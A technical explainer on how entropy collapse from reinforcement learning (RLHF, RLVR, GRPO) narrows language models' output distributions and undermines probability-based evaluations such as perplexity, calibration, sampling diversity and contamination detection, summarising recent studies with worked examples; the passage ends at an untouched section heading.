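# How entropy collapse from reinforcement learning distorts probability-based evaluation of language models

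## What evaluators read from a model's output probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Users see only the chosen tokens, but researchers who evaluate models often look at the probabilities as well, to judge whether a text was in a model's training data, how confident the model is in an answer, or how much a stage of training has changed it.

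Reinforcement learning, now a standard late stage of training, rewards some of a model's outputs over others, and in many cases the model ends up placing most of its probability on very few of them. This lowers the entropy of its output distribution, and researchers call a large drop entropy collapse. A measurement that relies on a wide spread of plausible outputs may then reflect little besides this narrowing, depending on what it computes.

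### The probability of a text

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, writes the probability of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink fast. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 7 in a trillion as a whole. Evaluators therefore work with the log-probability, the logarithm of $P(x)$, which turns the product into a sum. A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02 (logarithms here are natural ones). Long texts collect more negative terms than short ones, so it is common to divide by the length. Perplexity is a transform of that average:

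$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log P(x)\right)$$

The three-token text has a perplexity of 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 10 would mean that it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that, in practice, a language model's response of any reasonable length cannot have a probability above about 0.37. This holds as long as the model remains somewhat uncertain about each token. At a probability of 0.9999 per token, a 500-token response has a probability of 0.95, so the claim would fail for a model whose entropy had collapsed far enough.

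### Entropy, temperature and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over tokens $v$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

in units called nats. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. If it gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the entropy is 0.020 + 0.063 + 0.026 = 0.11 nats. The ranking of the tokens is the same in both cases. A change that makes likely outputs likelier and unlikely ones rarer without reordering them is called sharpening. Its end point is saturation, where probabilities sit so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly differ from one case to the next.

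Anyone who runs a model can sharpen or flatten its distribution without retraining, through a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$ the program samples from

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.5 the first distribution above becomes 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at 2 it becomes 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, but it changes the model's weights, so it can narrow the distribution at some positions, widen it at others, and change how tokens rank by probability.

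To compare two distributions, researchers usually turn to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. It resembles a distance but is not symmetric. It is 1.30 when $P$ is the spread-out distribution and $Q$ is the narrow one, and 0.60 when they are swapped. It also has no upper limit. If the narrow distribution gave its third token a probability of one in a million instead of 0.005, and the difference went to the first token, the 1.30 would rise to 3.00, while the narrow distribution's entropy would barely change. Most of the increase comes from a single token that the narrow model almost never produces. This sensitivity to rare tokens matters a good deal once a model has collapsed.

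### RLHF, RLVR and GRPO

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model that predicts them. Then they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker that returns a positive reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, which suits mathematics and programming. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$. If two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets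 an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the step, and the standard version adds a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. The checker gives the hundredth copy of a correct answer the same reward as a new derivation of it, which is one reason to expect entropy to fall.

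### Four quantities called entropy

The formula for entropy applies to any probability distribution, and a language model has several. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "entropy" or "policy entropy" without clearly specifying which distribution the term refers to.

**Token entropy** is the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over the positions of a response and then over many responses. It takes little compute, and training software logs it by default. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that token entropy in their GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and then fell to nearly zero.

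**Sequence entropy** is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, point out that both this and the token average go by the name of policy entropy, although they are different quantities. Sequence entropy equals the expected *sum* of the token entropies along a response. A model with 0.1 nats per token has a sequence entropy of 20 nats if its responses run to 200 tokens and 200 nats if they run to 2,000. Training that lengthens responses can therefore push the two in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues also split sequence entropy by the checker's verdict $R$ on a response $Y$ to a prompt $x$, with $p_+$ and $p_-$ as the chances of success and failure:

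$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p_+ H(Y \mid R{=}1, x) + p_- H(Y \mid R{=}0, x)$$

The same drop in total entropy can occur because the model succeeds or fails more consistently, because its wrong responses become less varied, or because its correct responses become less varied. Only the last is a loss of useful diversity, and the drop alone doesn't show which change occurred.

**Answer entropy** measures how much a model's final answers vary, regardless of the reasoning behind them. An evaluator samples $N$ responses to one question, counts how often each distinct answer appears, and applies the entropy formula to the frequencies. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks and found that RLVR lowered answer entropy in every comparison. Token entropy did not always fall too. In ProRL, a small model given a long course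 of reinforcement learning, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both measures fell in three other trained models. Steady or rising token entropy during training is therefore no proof that the answers still vary.

A model can have low answer entropy and still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer and found that answer entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty, including on questions the model almost never solved before reinforcement learning. On the harder questions, probability often concentrated on a wrong answer.

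**Semantic entropy** extends the idea to answers in free text, where two strings can differ and mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. The evaluator samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of responses in group $c$. Suppose ten responses to a question about the capital of France name Paris in three different wordings, four, three and two times, and name Lyon once. Over the strings the entropy is 1.28 nats. Over the meanings it is 0.33, because nine of the ten agree.

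Differences in wording also distort token entropy. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) splits the uncertainty at each position in a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, into three parts: whether to write a connective such as "wait" or "thus", which connective to write, and how to continue the substance. In the paper's constructed example, a position with 0.08 nats of uncertainty about substance has higher token entropy than one with 1.34 nats, because the choice of connective is open at the first and settled at the second. In models with mathematical pretraining or distilled reasoning, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. A fall in token entropy could therefore mean that a model has settled on particular connectives.

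In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use "semantic entropy" in a different sense, to mean the variety of planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". In their Qwen models, this variety increased during training even as token entropy fell for routine steps like arithmetic, which make up most of the text and so largely determine the average. They conclude that falling token entropy need not mean less exploration. Their result does not show that the solutions became more varied. Yu and colleagues sorted correct solutions by mathematical strategy and found at least some narrowing in every trained model for which they could report a result.

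### Four uses of the distribution

Many of the evaluations that follow produce a score and ask whether it separates two kinds of case, such as right and wrong answers. The usual yardstick is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

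If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all toward 1 doesn't change it if the order stays the same. If the scores become equal, or differ only by noise, the AUROC drops to about 0.5.

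Evaluators can score a text they supply by its log-probability or perplexity under the model. In multiple-choice tests, as Lambert describes, a question can count as solved if the correct option is the most likely. Tests for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data, look for text to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. All these methods assume that the model's probabilities still differ between texts for the reason under study. This requires enough spread in the probabilities for familiar text to stand out, and for the probabilities of text the model would never generate to be more than a by-product of training on something else.

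Some evaluators compare two distributions by computing a KL divergence, either between a trained model and its base model or between two runs of one model on different inputs. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compare runs of one model. They block its access to the prompt or to the chain of thought while it produces the answer, and treat the size of the shift in the answer distribution as a sign of how much the answer depended on the missing part. This comparison assumes that the distribution can shift gradually. When a model that is almost certain of its answer loses a relevant input, its distribution may barely change, or it may switch to another answer and produce a very large divergence. Jia and colleagues warn that one of their KL measures is confounded when answers are nearly deterministic.

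*Reading probability as confidence.* If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.7, it should be right about 70 percent of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of confidence, including agreement between samples and a number that the model states in words. According to the paper, token probabilities are easy to obtain but concern the next token, while the user wants to know about the answer. Reading them as confidence also assumes that they are spread out, with visibly lower probabilities for doubtful answers than for safe ones. A model that gives 0.99 to everything can still be right most of the time, but its probabilities no longer help the user tell which answers are doubtful.

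Some evaluators sample many responses instead of reading the probabilities directly. They may take a majority vote, compute semantic entropy to flag likely errors, or report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. These methods need alternative answers to be likely enough to appear in the samples. An answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 82 percent of batches of 20 samples, and one with a probability of 0.01 percent is missing from 99.8 percent. If all 20 responses are identical, the evaluator can't tell from them whether the answer is well supported or the model has merely stopped producing others.

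## How reinforcement learning narrows the distribution

Reinforcement learning updates a model based on the responses it samples. A correct response that the model already gives half the time appears in almost every batch, is rewarded and becomes even more likely. An equally correct response with a probability of one in ten thousand will probably never be sampled, so it gets no reward. Its probability also tends to shrink as the common response's grows, because probabilities must add up to 1. After a few hundred such updates, very few responses can account for most of the probability.

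### One update, step by step

Suppose a model has only four possible responses to a prompt. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. C and D are wrong and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.6. If we leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a response's advantage is its reward minus this average, or 0.4 for the correct responses and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

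A language model computes its probabilities from logits, raw scores that it exponentiates and then rescales to sum to 1. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plain policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit of response $a$ by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is its probability and $A(a)$ its advantage. The change is proportional to $\pi(a)$ because the model samples likely responses more often. With $\eta = 1$, the logits of A and B rise by 0.20 and 0.04, and those of C and D fall by 0.18 and 0.06. The new probabilities are 0.576, 0.098, 0.236 and 0.089. B loses a little probability to A even though B is correct. Entropy falls from 1.17 to 1.10 nats.

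For a step of this kind in a state $s$ (the prompt and any text so far), Cui and colleagues derive the approximate change in entropy:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\; \pi(a\mid s)A(s,a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when likely responses tend to have high advantages. In the example, the covariance is 0.05, which underestimates the actual fall of 0.07 because the formula is exact only for very small steps. If B were the only correct response, the covariance would be −0.02 and entropy would rise. Rewarding correct answers therefore lowers entropy when the model's most likely responses are mostly correct, but can raise it otherwise.

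The derivation assumes that every response in every state has its own logit, whereas in a neural network all the logits depend on shared weights. Cui and colleagues checked it by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO without clipping. The covariance closely followed the rate at which entropy fell and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, as expected if it reflects how often the most likely response is correct. It also varied greatly across tokens. At the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02 percent.

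### Entropy and accuracy

The same paper reports training runs on 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. These runs had no KL penalty and no other device to keep entropy up. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and token entropy $H$:

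$$R = -a\exp(H) + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Under the formula, accuracy reaches its maximum, $-a+b$, when entropy reaches zero. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model would score 0.37 at an entropy of 0.5 nats and at most 0.5 at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

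The predictions are impressive, but they don't establish that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change fast at the start and then level off, so a curve with two free constants can fit their relationship fairly easily. Cui and colleagues do not call the law universal, and they note that researchers using other models or other training data have seen different patterns.

### The optimum of the KL-regularized objective

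One can also ask where training would end if it ran perfectly. Many algorithms maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model $q$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the answer. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives $r(y) - \beta(\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + 1) + \lambda = 0$. Solving for $p(y)$ yields

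$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the base model's distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings this target puts most of its probability on a single high-reward region by construction, whatever algorithm the developers use to reach it. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses:

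$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

When rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. When rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct responses under a right-or-wrong checker, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. A correct solution that starts with a probability of 0.3 stays a hundred times as likely as one that starts with 0.003, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving slightly higher rewards to good responses that are rare under the base model. In this example, an extra reward of $\beta\log 100$, or 0.0046, for the rarer solution would make the two equally likely.

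The equal-reward case explains less of the collapse than the paper's title suggests. Wu and colleagues show that as the penalty approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses. This restricted distribution keeps all the base model's variety among correct responses and can have higher entropy than the base model. If the base model gives 0.9 to one wrong response and 0.01 to each of ten correct ones, the restriction raises entropy from 0.56 to 2.30 nats. This is a counterexample to a theorem in the same paper, which states that RLVR can never raise entropy. A model that started with several likely solutions and now repeats one of them has narrowed more than this optimum requires.

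This can happen because, under the update rule above, a logit changes in proportion to the response's current probability, so the more likely of two equally good responses gains more. Without a KL penalty, every distribution over correct responses earns the same expected reward, so nothing in the objective would bring B back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of more common outcomes.

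### What raises and lowers entropy in practice

The most systematic experiments come from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-Math-17K, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Before this training, the model's token entropy was about 0.37 nats and its accuracy was 20.4 percent. This accuracy and those below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per question.

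| Training variant | Token entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Upper clip bound raised | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Lower clip bound loosened | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Lower clip bound tightened | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 |
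| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 |

GRPO clips updates based on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. By default, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 0.8. The upper bound mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the bound takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can never reach the bound, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Raising the upper bound to 1.28 let rare tokens with a positive advantage gain more probability, and entropy rose above its starting level. Reducing the lower bound to 0.72 let rare tokens with a negative advantage lose more probability and made the entropy collapse slightly worse.

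Xu and colleagues observed the same mechanism. In their runs, updates to most of the tokens that hit the upper bound would have raised entropy, while updates to most of those that hit the lower bound would have lowered it.

To save computation, developers often split a batch of responses into several parts and update the model after each one. Every update after the first is "off-policy", because a slightly older version of the model generated the data. Jin and colleagues found that more of these updates amplified the existing trend in entropy, which fell faster with default clipping and rose faster with the raised upper bound.

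Entropy can collapse even without clipping or outdated data. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and entropy still fell to nearly zero. Jin and colleagues report a higher entropy, 0.118, with one update per batch. A likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues almost tripled the learning rate for this run to compensate for making fewer updates.

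Jin and colleagues also trained models on subsets of the problems. Smaller subsets led to lower final entropy. With one exception, subsets built by clustering similar problems also led to lower entropy than random subsets of the same size. A model trained on 616 clustered problems was about as accurate as one trained on the full set, so you can't tell from good benchmark scores how narrow the training data were.

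Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages produced the lowest entropy in the table, and training only on tokens with non-positive advantages produced the highest. An update on a token with a positive advantage raises its probability and lowers the probability of all its alternatives. Most such tokens in a batch are ones the model already favoured. An update on a token with a negative advantage has the opposite effect. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main driver of entropy collapse. This agrees with the covariance result but is less precise, because an update on a rare token with a positive advantage raises entropy.

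Across the table, entropy varies by a factor of 60, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark varies by only about three percentage points. Other properties are more sensitive to entropy collapse. In the same experiments, deeper collapse was associated with more overconfidence in wrong answers.

### Preventing the collapse during training

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the model for keeping its next-token distribution spread out. It is hard to tune for language models. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not beat the other settings on accuracy. A KL penalty toward the base model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy got worse. Xu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.01 and found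 that entropy grew uncontrollably after about 400 steps and response length increased sharply.

The entropy bonus applies to every token, which can hurt accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it raised token entropy in Qwen2.5-7B while validation accuracy stagnated, which they attribute to extra variation in routine text, where variation is useless. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 math problems, the model trained with the bonus scored 57.4 percent, while the one trained with GRPO alone scored 77.6 percent.

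Jin and colleagues had more success with an adaptive version, which applies the bonus only when entropy drops below a target and adjusts its strength during training. They set the target to the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended at 34.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for GRPO with four updates per batch. The model became much more accurate without a lasting fall in token entropy, which is the clearest evidence against reading the law of Cui and colleagues as a fixed trade of entropy for accuracy. The margin over ordinary GRPO is small, though, and almost disappears in the average over five benchmarks.

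More targeted methods act on the tokens that change entropy most. Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2 percent of them in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. When the baseline's entropy plateaued, entropy with the penalty was still more than ten times higher. Average accuracy rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent in the smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent in the larger. Raising the upper clip bound gave 38.8 and 47.2 percent, and those runs became unstable later in training. Xu and colleagues instead estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the two groups so that their effects cancel out. This gave the best average accuracy in their comparison, 52.4 percent. Single-update GRPO reached 50.1 percent even though its entropy had collapsed, slightly above the 49.8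 percent from raising the clip bound. The gains from these methods may therefore come partly from other features of the training recipe.

### When a fall in entropy is a loss

All the experiments on causes and prevention so far track token entropy, which rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B even as answer entropy fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may add more points where the model is uncertain. That fits DAPO-32B, whose average response grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens, but not ProRL, whose responses shrank from 10,422 to 6,479. The two measures can also rank models trained from the same base in opposite orders. Skywork-7B has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

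Token entropy can also fall while planning stays varied, as Wang and colleagues found in their Qwen models. When they compared two training methods on MiMo-VL-7B, a vision-language model, token entropy collapsed under both, and the method that kept planning phrases more varied ended with higher accuracy. Fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens they examined belonged to planning phrases, so token entropy mostly measures variation in wording or calculation.

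Some of the fall in entropy is correct learning. If only one next step is valid, a good model should put nearly all its probability on it. One can rarely count the valid steps in ordinary text, so Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, used mazes. They fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 solved mazes, trained them with RLVR on 12,000 more, and compared the models before and after RLVR. After RLVR, the models spread their visits over fewer positions across repeated attempts at the same maze. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the visits fell from 2.34 to 1.81. Part of this drop came from "halls", corridor positions with only one way forward, where entropy should fall.

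To test whether RLVR had also reduced the probability of valid alternatives, Saha and colleagues blocked every move into a wall, so Qwen3-8B could choose only legal moves. Without the block, the model solved 7.6 percent of 500 mazes before RLVR and 13.0 percent after it. With the block, it solved 62.6 percent before RLVR and only 39.2 percent after. RLVR had taught the model to avoid walls, but that skill no longer helped once the block was in place, and the model's narrower choice among legal moves put it at a disadvantage. RLVR did make the model more likely to turn back at dead ends, raising the average probability it gave to doing so from 0.7 to 15 percent.

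Saha and colleagues found a similar narrowing in mathematics. They took 200 partly finished solutions, sampled 128 continuations of each, and had another language model group the continuations by meaning. RLVR lowered the entropy over these groups by 0.17 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.43 in Gemma-3-12B, so the continuations became less varied in meaning, not only in wording. Even so, the trained models were better at reaching the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step.

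### When entropy looks healthy

A stable entropy curve isn't proof of good reasoning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied language models trained as agents, which act over several turns, and found some that wrote varied reasoning with little connection to the task in front of them. They call this template collapse. To describe it, they split the entropy of the reasoning $Z$ over all inputs $X$ into two parts:

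$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning for a given input, which entropy measurements during training are meant to capture. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the extent to which the reasoning depends on the input. If a model answers eight equally common questions by picking one of eight stock arguments at random, $H(Z)$ is 2.08 nats, all of it variety within each question, and the mutual information is zero. If a model instead gives each question its own fixed, fitting argument, $H(Z)$ is the same, but all of it is mutual information. The second model is the useful one, but it looks collapsed when judged by $H(Z\mid X)$, while the useless first model looks healthy.

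In *RAGEN-2*, mutual information correlated with task performance much more strongly than entropy did. The paper proposes that when all responses to a prompt earn about the same reward, the model has little to learn from, so the regularization terms in the objective dominate the update and make the reasoning depend less on the input. Selecting prompts with more varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance.

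Rising entropy can even be a warning of reward collapse, in which a model that has been improving suddenly loses most of its reward. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down for at least 10. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on several datasets, the collapse began between steps 160 and 600 and came with a sharp rise in token entropy. They deliberately chose training settings prone to collapse, so their runs don't show how common it is.

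They then filtered the updates by their predicted effect on entropy. Removing updates with a large predicted increase kept training stable in all four combinations of model and dataset that they tested. Removing both these and updates with a large predicted decrease was worse than using no filter. Gemma3-4B, trained on the MATH-500 problems, collapsed after about 250 steps, compared with about 500 without a filter.

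## Log-probability tests for benchmark contamination

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outside evaluators try to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular question, which is called membership inference. To evaluate a membership inference test, researchers train a model on some questions and hold back others. They then compute the test's score for each question and report the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups.

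### How the detectors work

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of a given text. In supervised fine-tuning, the text is a ready-made answer to a prompt. One step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the logit of the token that comes next in the text by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's logit by $\eta$ times its own probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the text continues with the third. With $\eta = 1$, the third token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.46. The logit increase is largest for the least probable tokens, so after a few passes the text contains fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

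The simplest detector flags text with unusually low perplexity. Many papers use the "loss" instead, the average negative log-probability per token. It is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it ranks texts in the same order and has the same AUROC. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at the set $S_K$ of the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{t \in S_K} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

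The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very unlikely, and that training on the text makes those tokens more likely. For example, a ten-token text might have eight tokens with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.01. If training raises the two unlikely tokens to 0.2, perplexity falls from 2.73 to 1.50 and Min-20% rises from −4.61 to −1.61.

A later version, Min-K%++, subtracts the mean log-probability under the model's distribution at each position from the token's log-probability, then divides by the standard deviation. The mean is the negative of the token entropy, and the standard deviation shrinks toward zero as the distribution collapses. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely one scores −3. At 0.999 and 0.001, it scores about −32, so a single rare token can dominate the result.

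An evaluator can apply these formulas to the benchmark question, a reference solution, or the model's own response. The choice matters a good deal after reinforcement learning. When a model samples its response at a temperature of 1, the expected loss at each position equals the token entropy there, since both are the average of $-\log p$ under the same distribution. A perplexity test on the model's own responses is therefore close to a test for low entropy.

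### What a reward does to these scores

RLVR gives the model no text to imitate. For a question $q$, the update follows the sum of $A_i \nabla \log \pi(o_i \mid q)$ over the sampled responses $o_i$, which conditions on the question but does not include the reference solution. A response's logit changes in proportion to its current probability, whereas maximum likelihood changes the logit most when the text is unlikely. If the model has one chance in $10^{40}$ of writing the reference solution word for word, RLVR will practically never change that solution's probability directly. The probability can still change indirectly, because all outputs depend on the same weights.

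Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured how far it moves. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 prompts, including 64 from the MATH-500 benchmark, and held back another 64 MATH-500 problems. The model solved each of these 128 problems in some but not all of 32 attempts, so the 64 used in training could produce nonzero advantages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the reference solutions for the same number of epochs. The detectors scored the reference solutions.

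| Training | Loss, AUROC | Min-K%, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised, 1 pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised, 2 passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, 10 steps | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, 20 steps | 0.494 | 0.500 |

RLVR raised the loss on the reference solutions to seen problems by 0.56 nats per token, so the model became less likely to write them. The loss rose equally for unseen problems, and the difference between the two groups stayed below 0.01 nats. Accuracy separated the groups slightly better. Before training, the model succeeded in 14.1 percent of attempts at the seen problems and 13.2 percent at the unseen ones. Afterwards, the rates were 17.0 and 8.8 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so this evidence is weak too.

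A narrowed distribution cannot have caused the detectors' failure in this experiment. They already performed at chance before RLVR began, so there was no signal to erase, and RLVR did not create one. The training objective alone explains the result.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) report seemingly contrary evidence in *Extracting alignment data in open models* from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Many of the questions in its reinforcement learning data had become more likely than under the base model, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. When the researchers gave the model only the opening of its prompt template and sampled 100,000 continuations, some reproduced training questions word for word.

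The likelihood comparison covers only training questions. Unseen questions in the same style may have gained just as much likelihood, as the reference solutions did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Some of the questions may also have been in the base model's pretraining data. Still, the result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning leaves the probability of its training questions unchanged, though it remains unclear whether the change can distinguish seen questions from unseen ones.

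Word-for-word recall is better evidence of exposure than a high probability, because chance rarely produces a long exact match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests recent models for such recall and reports that some base models write out whole benchmark questions and their reference answers when the prompt contains neither. Failure to reproduce a question is only weak evidence that the model never saw it.

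### RL-MIA and Self-Critique

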